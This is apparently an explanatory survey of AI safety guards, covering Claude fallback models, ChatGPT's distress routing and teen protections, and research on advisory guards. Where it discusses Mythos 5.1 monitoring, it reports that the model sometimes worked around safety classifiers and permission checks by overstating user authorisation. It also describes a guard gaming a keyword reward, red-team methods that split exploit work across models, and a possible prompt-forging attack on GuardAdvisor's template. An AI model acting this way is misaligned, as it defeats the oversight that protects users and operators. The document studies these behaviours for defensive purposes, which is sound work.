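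Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November with the same arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Fable retains strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, likewise describes one model with two sets of guardrails and says that only authorised organisations can use the looser set.

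### The cost to users

Fallback makes a service less predictable. A developer who builds a product on Fable 5 cannot be sure that it will write every answer, and the switch to Opus may come in the middle of a long task. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios in September that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. His company benefits when customers use several models, so his account is not neutral, but it suggests that some customers did not consider Opus an adequate substitute.

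The visible notice and the reasons sent to developers partly address this complaint, because developers can record each fallback, repeat the task elsewhere or warn the customer. But they cannot know beforehand which harmless requests will trigger the guard, and Anthropic changed which requests it flagged several times in the first three months.

Researchers lose more. A virologist who sends a legitimate question to Fable 5 gets an answer from a model that Anthropic chose partly because it is worse at such questions. Anthropic's main response is its verification programmes. These address the right problem, because checking the person can establish their identity and permission, which a conversation can't. How much the programmes help depends on how many researchers are admitted and how long approval takes. At launch, Anthropic planned to enrol only a small number of biologists.

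The guards also reduce customers' privacy. For Mythos-class models, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. Because customers objected, Anthropic had by September offered businesses new safeguards, which it says can protect data as well as keeping none would.

### How much harm the guards miss

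Anthropic published the size of the August reduction in biology fallbacks but gave no figure for harmful requests the new classifier misses. It said only that it had verified the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

The 85% reduction is hard to interpret without a miss rate. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update involved harmful requests. After the update, 150 fallbacks remain. These could include all 10 harmful requests, which would mean the classifier has become much more precise, or only five, which would mean Fable 5 now answers the other five. The reduction is 85% in both cases. The detailed rewriting of the rules probably did improve precision, but the published number does not prove it.

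Anthropic has released more information about cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's guards reached the maximum recall on Anthropic's own set of harmful examples, so that test can no longer reveal their weaknesses.

The tests with active attackers are therefore more useful. In one, an automated attacker had 400 calls to the guarded model for each task. It could tell when the guards had blocked it and could return to an earlier point to try another approach. Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5. In another, Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

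Human testers at Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they got one by dividing the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and having a less capable second model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to what the testers could have done without it. But the result also shows why a guard that checks one conversation at a time can miss a larger plan, particularly when part of the work is done on another company's model.

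The main model may also try to get around a guard. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Red-teaming normally tests whether a person can defeat the guard, so it could easily miss this kind of failure.

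## ChatGPT: moving distressed users to a different model and to human help

ChatGPT's safety routing, which OpenAI began testing in September 2025, can switch to a different model when it detects distress, usually to protect the user. Fable 5's guards also switch models, but they pass the request to a weaker one to keep a dangerous ability from the user.

A bare refusal works badly for distressed users. Unlike someone refused ransomware, who loses nothing they should have had, a user who mentions suicide and gets a refusal may stop talking about it, and may not have told anyone else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend before her death.

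Carrying on as normal is risky too, because a main model that tends to agree with users may affirm hopeless or delusional ideas. OpenAI therefore wants ChatGPT to withhold dangerous details but keep the conversation going. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The example reply acknowledges the fear but states that no aircraft can do this. It also includes calming exercises, mentions doctors, friends and the American crisis line 988, and includes a question about what feels most frightening.

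### The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's plan

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Until then, OpenAI had responded to users who expressed such thoughts by offering hotline information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*.

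Other plaintiffs have sued. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a California court had coordinated mental-health cases into one proceeding, and that lawyers intended to file more. The company asks people to reserve judgment, saying initial filings often leave out important circumstances.

A week after the Raines filed their suit, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. The user would therefore get a model that was better at handling the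 conversation, whereas with Fable 5 the user gets a weaker one.

### What OpenAI confirmed and what users inferred

In late September 2025, users noticed ChatGPT switching models during conversations. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router that could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive conversations. The router decides separately for each message, so a switch is temporary. ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask.

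Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than the "acute distress" in OpenAI's announcement. Neither is precise enough for readers to predict which messages the router will move.

Users trying to work out what triggered the switch identified a model called gpt-5-chat-safety from technical data attached to ChatGPT's replies. The Decoder reports that there also appeared to be a second special model for requests that might be illegal.

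*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) is the most detailed user analysis and covers 48 interactions. In one pair of messages, Lex asked ChatGPT to condense its last reply. The plain request stayed with the selected model, but the request went to gpt-5-chat-safety when Lex added praise and a pet name for the chatbot. Lex concluded that any emotional or personal wording triggers the router.

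The data don't support such a broad conclusion. A single pair doesn't show whether the difference came from the wording, the earlier conversation or chance. Lex also looked for common features only among messages that had triggered a switch, so this can't show how many emotional messages the router did not move. The analysis is reasonable evidence that the router moved some harmless messages in September 2025, but it gives no false positive rate.

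### From reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant

Reasoning models take longer to answer, which is a drawback when the user is in distress. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise and support distressed users better. The router then began sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). A support document quoted in BleepingComputer's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* states that GPT-5 Instant by then did as well on these conversations as GPT-5 Thinking.

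Anyone already using GPT-5 Instant would not have noticed this routing. It mattered more to people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that some users had become attached to.

By May 2026, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) focuses on training the default model to handle distress itself, and it is unclear how often ChatGPT still switches models when a user is distressed. OpenAI has also made ChatGPT's response depend on more than the current conversation.

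OpenAI has also added safety summaries, which are short factual notes about a user's earlier conversations. A separate model writes them in rare, high-risk situations. Without such a note, ChatGPT would have no reason to be cautious if a user described suicidal thoughts on Monday and then asked an ordinary-looking question about medicines in a new conversation on Thursday. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and says ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

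The other addition is the user's predicted age. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has placed anyone it estimates to be under 18 in ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter instructions, classifiers and settings. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* says this can happen even if the user has entered an adult's date of birth. Adults can leave by verifying their age.

### How common distress is and how ChatGPT responds

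In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of sensitive conversation and two comparisons of its models' replies. In the first comparison, psychiatrists and psychologists compared replies from the updated GPT-5 with those from GPT-4o. In the second, OpenAI used an automated test to compare the updated GPT-5 with the August version.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
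|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in the automated test, August GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable replies in the automated test, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

For suicide, the first row counts users with explicit signs of planning or intent, while the second also counts messages with implicit signs. NPR estimates from these data that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week.

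More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the safety of the models' replies. The comparison with GPT-4o covers more than 1,800 replies. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their judgements. Two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree half the time, so the ratings are informative, but the clinicians still disagreed fairly often.

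OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. The updated GPT-5 failed about one in eleven of the suicide and self-harm cases. OpenAI estimates that undesired replies in real conversations fell by 65% each for psychosis and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It warns that such conversations are hard to detect. The estimates probably leave out any that it missed.

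All these figures measure the quality of replies, not the router's recall or false positive rate. Recall matters because a good model can help only if the router sends it the user's message.

About 500 messages in a million contain signs of suicidal thoughts. At that rate, a guard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5% would be wrong in 11 of every 12 flags. These false positives do little damage if a flag only changes the model, but there would be far too many of them if every flag alerted a parent. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and accepts some false positives to detect more of the real cases.

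### Long and repeated conversations

OpenAI has said that long conversations are particularly challenging. For its October 2025 update, it built a test from realistic long conversations that it expected to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported that further training had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A score already above 95% cannot rise by 50%, so the 2026 test must have been harder or have measured something different. OpenAI gave no starting scores, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

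When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI found this model largely comparable to the previous default, GPT-5.3 Instant, on standard tests, so much of the gain across conversations may come from the safety summaries.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. A factual error in a summary could make ChatGPT treat somebody as suicidal in a later, unrelated conversation. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies generated with and without the summaries.

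### Independent tests

Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, describes a less favourable 2025 test in which a watchdog group's researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT usually warned them against dangerous behaviour but then gave them detailed, personalised plans for it. This research appeared shortly before OpenAI announced the router, so it shows the problem OpenAI was trying to solve but does not measure how well the router works.

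The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, is more useful for judging the current system. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology. The institute ran the same prompts on the same kinds of account before and after the August launch, with more than 4,000 prompts in total.

After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than one in four cases where the institute thought it should have. It also fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of the five most severe harms. Some protections still worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others were worse than before the launch.

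Clinicians might disagree about some of the missed referrals, as they did in OpenAI's own study. OpenAI may also have changed ChatGPT in other ways between the two rounds, so the new teen features may not explain every difference. Even so, a miss rate above 25% is unacceptable for a product that OpenAI markets on its protections for teenagers. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies whose products it assesses, but says it has full editorial control.

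### Crisis lines, trusted contacts and parents

A referral to human help can simply be a message with the number of a crisis line. A mistaken referral does little harm, but the user has to make the call. OpenAI has added two ways of contacting someone other than the user.

Adults can use Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026. The user names a person in advance, and ChatGPT alerts that person if it detects a serious safety risk. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and found no mention of the feature during setup. When she asked ChatGPT about it by voice, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations. The company also reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

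Suicide-prevention experts were cautiously positive. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before an emergency. People in peer support groups had told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, said people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. They may be reluctant to name anyone, and the feature doesn't help users who haven't set it up.

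Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts. If ChatGPT's systems detect possible signs of serious self-harm, trained reviewers examine the case before OpenAI decides whether to notify the parents. OpenAI shares only the information that parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. In August 2026, OpenAI announced additional alerts about eating disorders.

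Human review should prevent many false alarms, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that alerts to parents often failed to arrive. Its testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute infers that the trigger depends on an account's history rather than on how serious a teenager's messages are. Waiting for a pattern reduces false alarms, but a parent may not learn of a teenager's first disclosure, even if it is serious.

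Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group of reviewers responsible for millions of messages cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. If so, a guard with better recall would not help much by itself, because it would lengthen their queue.

### The November 2026 child-safety interventions

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced warnings for users who try to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT. These users are a danger to others, but OpenAI still combines enforcement with an offer of help.

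Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that when a user's attempt triggers detection, ChatGPT interrupts it with a warning that explains the consequences and points the user toward help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available during the pause. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

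OpenAI took advice from Protect Children and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, two organisations that work to prevent child sexual abuse. It also consulted two university researchers who had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. The announcement gives no results for the warnings in ChatGPT itself.

A false positive here is much worse than an unnecessary change of model, because the user loses a conversation and a day's access and is warned about a serious crime. Victims are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged, because someone describing their own abuse may use much the same words as an offender. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, to produce guidance on how AI systems should respond to these disclosures.

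OpenAI released an image classifier on the same day and offers it free to vetted organisations. OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as much abuse. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct. One early partner, the company fal, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

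### What California and New York require

Two American states legally require companion chatbots to refer users at risk of harming themselves to crisis services. New York's law, Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write. When the companion detects them, it must refer the user to a crisis service. The companion must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

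California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to publish details of it on their websites. As in New York, the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. People who suffer harm from a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

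The two laws define a companion differently. California's covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. A general chatbot like ChatGPT could well qualify. ChatGPT fits New York's definition less clearly, because that law covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings.

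Neither law requires a company to switch models or alert relatives, and neither sets a minimum recall. California's annual reports will show how many referrals each company made, but not how many people should have received one and did not.

### Consent, age and privacy

Many paying subscribers objected to the router in September 2025. Samaa TV reported complaints that ChatGPT replaced the model subscribers had chosen, without clear notice or a way to turn the switching off. The Decoder cautions that the critics on OpenAI's Reddit forum are unusually engaged and technical, and that most users never choose a model.

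Turley answered that ChatGPT already switches models for questions that need more thought, and names the active model when asked. This is a weak reply to the complaint about notice, because users must suspect a switch before they think to ask. Fable 5 displays a notice after every fallback, and ChatGPT could do the same without labeling the user as distressed. The case for letting users turn the router off is weaker than the case for notice, because the people most attached to an agreeable older model may be the most likely to opt out, and some of them are the people OpenAI is trying to protect.

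Adults also complain that ChatGPT treats them like children. OpenAI deliberately accepts this risk. If it is unsure of a user's age, it applies the under-18 rules until the user proves they are an adult. The Youth AI Safety Institute found the opposite error in test accounts with an adult's date of birth. Over many days, ChatGPT never moved these accounts to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

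Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a plan on 30 October for ChatGPT to give less detail about past mass attacks, regardless of the user's age or reason for asking. The change will also affect historians and journalists. OpenAI is also developing ways for ChatGPT to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence.

The privacy objection is harder to resolve, because OpenAI has to keep notes on sensitive conversations to detect risk over time, and people have to read them for alerts to be sent carefully. A former reviewer told the Pulitzer Center investigation that the work felt like reading people's diaries. In September 2025 OpenAI did not automatically notify the authorities about suicidal users, for privacy reasons. A year later it reported making over 200 referrals to law enforcement in three months, but did not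 break down the reasons. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), it plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. To judge whether the loss of privacy is worthwhile, outsiders would need to know how many alerts and referrals were justified, how quickly they arrived and how many serious cases the system missed.

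## Guardian-as-an-Advisor: guards that steer the main model's answer

Fallback, as in Claude Fable 5, changes which model answers a flagged request. A guard can also keep the main model and steer it by adding advice to the request, sending a draft back for correction, or holding an action until a person approves it. These interventions should reduce over-refusal, because the user can still get an answer after a false alarm. Their weakness is that the reply still comes from the main model, which the guard is there to check.

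### Two designs from 2023

NVIDIA's open-source toolkit lets developers write dialogue flows, short scripts that fix what a chatbot does after a certain kind of message. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe three steps:

1. A language model reduces the user's message to a short standard description, guided by the developer's most similar examples.
2. If the description matches a flow, the flow sets the next step. Otherwise the language model proposes one.
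3. The language model writes a reply that carries out the step.

If the step for political questions is "inform cannot answer", for example, the model only chooses the wording. A flow can also run a safety check and replace the reply if the check fails. Without checks, gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of harmful requests. With checks on both the message and the reply, it blocked close to 99% of them, along with 2% of helpful requests. The three chained steps roughly tripled the cost and the delay, and the team advises developers not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety.

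A dialogue flow works best for situations the developer foresaw. *Bergeron* (Pisano, Yao and colleagues, 2023) instead writes new advice for each request. A second model checks the user's prompt for signs of an attack and, if it finds any, adds a critique that the main model receives as if from its own "conscience". The second model then checks the reply in the same way, and the main model rewrites it if necessary.

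The team wrote or collected 96 jailbreak prompts, plus 96 harmless prompts that used the same tricks for tasks such as planning a birthday party. In the table, the same model plays both roles.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, model alone | Attacks that succeed, with Bergeron | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.5% | 4.5% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.5% | 6% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.5% | 7% | 85% |
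| Mistral 7B | 72.5% | 29.5% | 7% |

### A label and an explanation

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, April 2026) proposes advice to the main model as a general replacement for blocking, and introduces GuardAdvisor, a guard trained to give it. The paper argues that a guard's definition of harm often conflicts with the rules the main model's developer chose. For instance, a strict guard in front of a creative-writing assistant will block stories that the assistant's rules allow.

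GuardAdvisor reads the user's request and outputs a label, "harmful" or "harmless", with a short explanation. It uses a single harmful label because a request often involves several harms, and the explanation can name them all. It can also add a note about honesty or robustness to a harmless request. An honesty note might warn that the user wants a live weather forecast, which the main model cannot look up. A robustness note identifies typing errors or odd spacing as harmless noise.

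Plainly harmless requests go to the main model unchanged. For all others, the software combines the guard's advice with the request, and the main model answers under its usual rules.

### One request through both kinds of guard

One of the team's two examples is a request for romantic writing. A user might ask for a passionate scene between two adult characters without saying how explicit it should be.

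A blocking guard can only allow or refuse a request. If it labels a request for an ordinary love scene as sexual content, the software sends the user a fixed refusal.

GuardAdvisor might also label the request harmful, but with an explanation that the danger is explicit content and that a romantic scene is acceptable. The main model reads the label and explanation along with the request. Its own rules permit romance, so it writes the scene without explicit detail, and the false alarm has little effect on the user.

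A well-trained main model might have written the same scene without a guard, so the example shows an advantage over blocking but not over using the main model alone.

### GuardSet and the training

Huang and colleagues built their dataset, GuardSet, from more than 55 public datasets with over 208,000 queries in total. They converted the existing labels to their own scheme and added noise to some harmless queries to create robustness examples. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote an explanation of 30 to 100 words for each query, and GPT-4o-mini removed examples whose explanation did not fit the label. Two people then checked 128 examples and found one error. About 35% of the training queries come from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and harmful prompts.

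Training had two stages. In the first, Qwen2.5-7B learned to imitate the labels and explanations. This made it far too cautious. It judged 97.8% of harmful test queries correctly but only 69.0% of harmless ones.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The guard wrote several answers to each query, a judge model scored each one 1 or 0, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. An earlier reward based on matching keywords had failed because the guard learned to exploit it. Given a request for British venues that skip age checks, the guard labelled the request "harmless", then explained at length why it was harmful. The judge model therefore gave a 1 only if the answer had exactly one label, the label was correct and the explanation agreed with it.

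Adding harmless datasets that the guard had not trained on in the first stage, then balancing the categories, raised its accuracy on harmless queries to 95.1%, but accuracy on harmful queries fell to 86.0%.

### Detection, over-refusal and answer quality

| Guard | Harmless queries judged correctly | Harmful queries judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.1% | 96.1% | 76.6% |
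| Llama Guard 4 | 64.4% | 94.2% | 79.3% |
| WildGuard | 91.7% | 89.1% | 90.4% |
| Granite Guardian | 92.1% | 89.1% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o as advisor | 95.4% | 87.4% | 91.4% |
| GuardAdvisor | 95.1% | 86.0% | 90.5% |

GuardAdvisor is about as accurate as the best blocking guards, with somewhat fewer false positives and more misses. A false positive rate near 5% is far too high for a blocking guard on a public service but may be acceptable for an advisor, because the user still gets an answer.

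Huang and colleagues claim that the method reduces over-refusal, but their evidence is the accuracy on harmless queries and two worked examples. They did not count how often the main model refused harmless requests with and without the advice.

Guardian-as-an-Advisor tested whether the advice improves answers, using GPT-4o-mini as the main model and harmless queries with robustness or honesty problems. A judge model compared each answer written with advice to one written without it. The table leaves out ties.

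| Source of the advice | Robustness, advised answer wins | Robustness, original wins | Honesty, advised answer wins | Honesty, original wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63.1% | 34.3% | 68.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.1% | 52.2% | 64.0% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o | 39.5% | 59.1% | 54.5% | 44.1% |

GPT-4o was slightly better than GuardAdvisor at detection, yet its advice on noisy text made the answers worse, which suggests that a guard can classify well and still give poor advice. The honesty result probably overstates the benefit, because the judge was told to rank admitting a limitation above solving the user's problem, and the advice points out the limitation.

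To save time, the main model can begin its answer while GuardAdvisor reads the request. If advice arrives, the software interrupts the main model, which then starts again. The reported delay is small. Total running time rose by 2% to 3% when 0.1% of requests were harmful and by 8% to 10% when 10% were. The guard added only about 20 milliseconds per request, too little for a model of this size to write an explanation, so the figures are probably averages over many requests processed at once. They also appear to leave out false alarms, which make the main model start again too.

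### Does the main model follow the advice?

Huang and colleagues offer a formal argument that advice is nearly as safe as blocking:

risk with advice ≤ risk with blocking + β

β is the largest probability that the main model gives a harmful answer after the guard flags a request. Of 1,000 harmful requests, GuardAdvisor would flag about 860. A blocking guard with the same recall would stop all 860. With GuardAdvisor, if the main model still gave a harmful answer to 5% of flagged requests, about 43 of the 860 would get one.

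The team did not measure β but expects it to be very small, because a specific explanation makes a refusal more likely. Developers can make β zero by forcing the reply to begin as a refusal, as the team points out, but this turns the advisor back into a blocking guard.

Other experiments suggest that compliance varies a good deal. In Bergeron, Mistral as the second model flagged 79% of attacks, but the whole system stopped only 70.5%, so at least a tenth of the flagged attacks still succeeded.

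The best evidence for advice comes from tests on AI agents. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems that use the same guard model. One ends the task when the guard flags a problem, while the other explains the problem to the agent and lets it continue. The agent, GPT-4o, was tested on AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in material that the agent reads while working for an honest user.

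| System | Attacks that succeed | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Guard ends the task | 0.95% | 20.8% |
| Guard gives feedback | 1.16% | 42.8% |

Feedback doubled the number of completed tasks with almost no loss of safety, even though the system that ended tasks also had an extra input filter. In another test, with a smaller agent, 7% of attacks succeeded when the agent received the guard's full analysis, compared with 26% when it received only the safety rating.

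*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for a guard that predicts the consequences of an agent's next action. In office-style digital tasks, agents that could consult the guard changed their action afterwards in 88% to 95% of cases, but the team found a safety improvement in at most 20% of cases. The two rates have different denominators. Optional advice raised the safety score for two of the four agents and lowered it for the other two. When the guard could also block actions, the score rose for all four, but the agents used about six times as many tokens as without a guard.

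Many designs therefore combine advice with a block. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026) stops an unsafe computer action and briefly explains why, so that the agent can propose a different one. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) adds a limit on retries, after which the guard blocks the action permanently and alerts a person. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), giving agents a reason increased their rate of recovery from denied actions from 5.5% to 9.1%, but did not significantly improve overall task success.

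A guard can also correct the text directly. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an academic policy assistant whose guard fixes minor violations in draft replies and rejects drafts with major ones. If a question is out of scope, the assistant suggests related questions it can answer. Rewriting does not rely on the main model following the guard's advice, but the guard has to write well enough to replace the main model's text.

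### Jailbroken models and wrong advice

Advice is least dependable when the main model has already accepted a jailbreak, because the jailbreak and the advice are then conflicting instructions in the same prompt. Bergeron's results show that the main model often follows the advice despite fixed attacks, but the attackers did not know about the guard and could not adapt to it.

GuardAdvisor's format looks easy to attack. The published template places the advice after the user's request, introduced by one line of ordinary text. An attacker could tell the main model to ignore whatever follows, or add a forged line of advice that approves the request. GuardAdvisor also does not check the final answer. A separate output guard that can block answers would cover this gap but would bring back some false refusals.

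A guard's wrong advice can do harm whether it raises a false alarm or misses harmful content. A capable main model may disregard a false alarm. In Bergeron's tests, for example, GPT-4 flagged 13% of ordinary exam questions but still answered nearly all of the flagged ones. However, a model that can do this can also disregard correct warnings.

Less capable systems may become useless instead. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions of their guard that could block, the agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so the safety score alone would not have revealed the failure.

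False reassurance is more dangerous. In one case that Zhao and colleagues examined, the guard predicted no risk, and the agent then went ahead without further checks. GuardAdvisor usually avoids this problem by adding nothing to requests it classifies as harmless. But if it misclassified a harmful request as one that merely raised an honesty problem, its advice to the main model would begin with a statement that the request was harmless.

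### Safety Sentry: asking a person

Sometimes neither the guard nor the main model has the information to decide. If an agent is about to record a payment that "some say" will arrive today, a guard's advice can't establish whether the payment is real. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter guard that reviews each action before an agent takes it and chooses whether to carry it out, ask a person or refuse.

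The correct decision for the payment is to ask the user. In another case, a user wants to delete an overdue invoice to remove it from a financial report. The guard refuses because the user is trying to conceal a record, and the user's confirmation would not make that acceptable.

The guard gives each decision a probability. It refuses if refusal is the most likely of the three. Otherwise it compares the other two:

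q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

The agent proceeds if q reaches a threshold and asks otherwise. With probabilities of 0.60 for executing, 0.30 for asking and 0.10 for refusing, q is 0.67. The thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error were 0.78 for a password manager and 0.50 for a database service, so the agent would ask with the password manager and proceed with the database service. Changing the threshold never overrides a refusal.

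Chen and colleagues trained the guard on 7,767 actions, about half of them from office software they ran themselves. Two language models labelled the actions using 14 written patterns, and the researchers settled disagreements. Some training examples include a user's standing preferences. For example, one user requires a password on public links to a certain file, while another has approved links without one. The guard should ask the first user and proceed for the second.

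| Result on 1,436 test actions | Safety Sentry | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 91.0% | 72.7% |
| Unacceptable actions refused | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Safe actions that led to a needless question | 5.1% | 13.5% |
| Actions carried out when the guard should have asked | 5.0% | 14.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the 18 other models tested, but it had only a short description of the rules, while Safety Sentry had trained on thousands of examples labelled under them. On an email service that the team had kept out of training, Safety Sentry's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank to nine actions out of 198 (85.4% accuracy against 80.8%).

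The guard takes 1.57 seconds per action, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent itself. Needless questions may be a bigger problem than the delay, because people who receive too many tend to approve them without reading. If errors are independent, a 5.1% rate would cause at least one needless question in about 40% of tasks with ten safe actions. At the email service's rate of 16.5%, that would rise to over 80%. The experiments score only the guard's decisions, not how carefully people would answer its questions.

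## Llama Guard 4 and other guards for images, audio and video

Many main models accept images, audio and video as well as text. A text guard cannot judge those other inputs, but it still returns a verdict. In tests for *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, Qwen3Guard read only the text of prompts that also contained an image or a video. Guards built for text and images read only the text when the prompt contained a video. A developer who looked only at the verdicts would not notice that the guards had skipped part of the prompt.

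An image can be harmful on its own, such as a photograph of extreme violence. It can also contain harmful words, which reach the main model as pixels and bypass a text guard. A recording can be harmful because of a sound or a voice, such as a clone of a politician's voice used to spread a false story. Sometimes each part of the input is harmless but the combination is harmful. *OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the message "I want to fly" sent with a picture of a person standing on a rooftop.

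### A harmless picture and a harmless question

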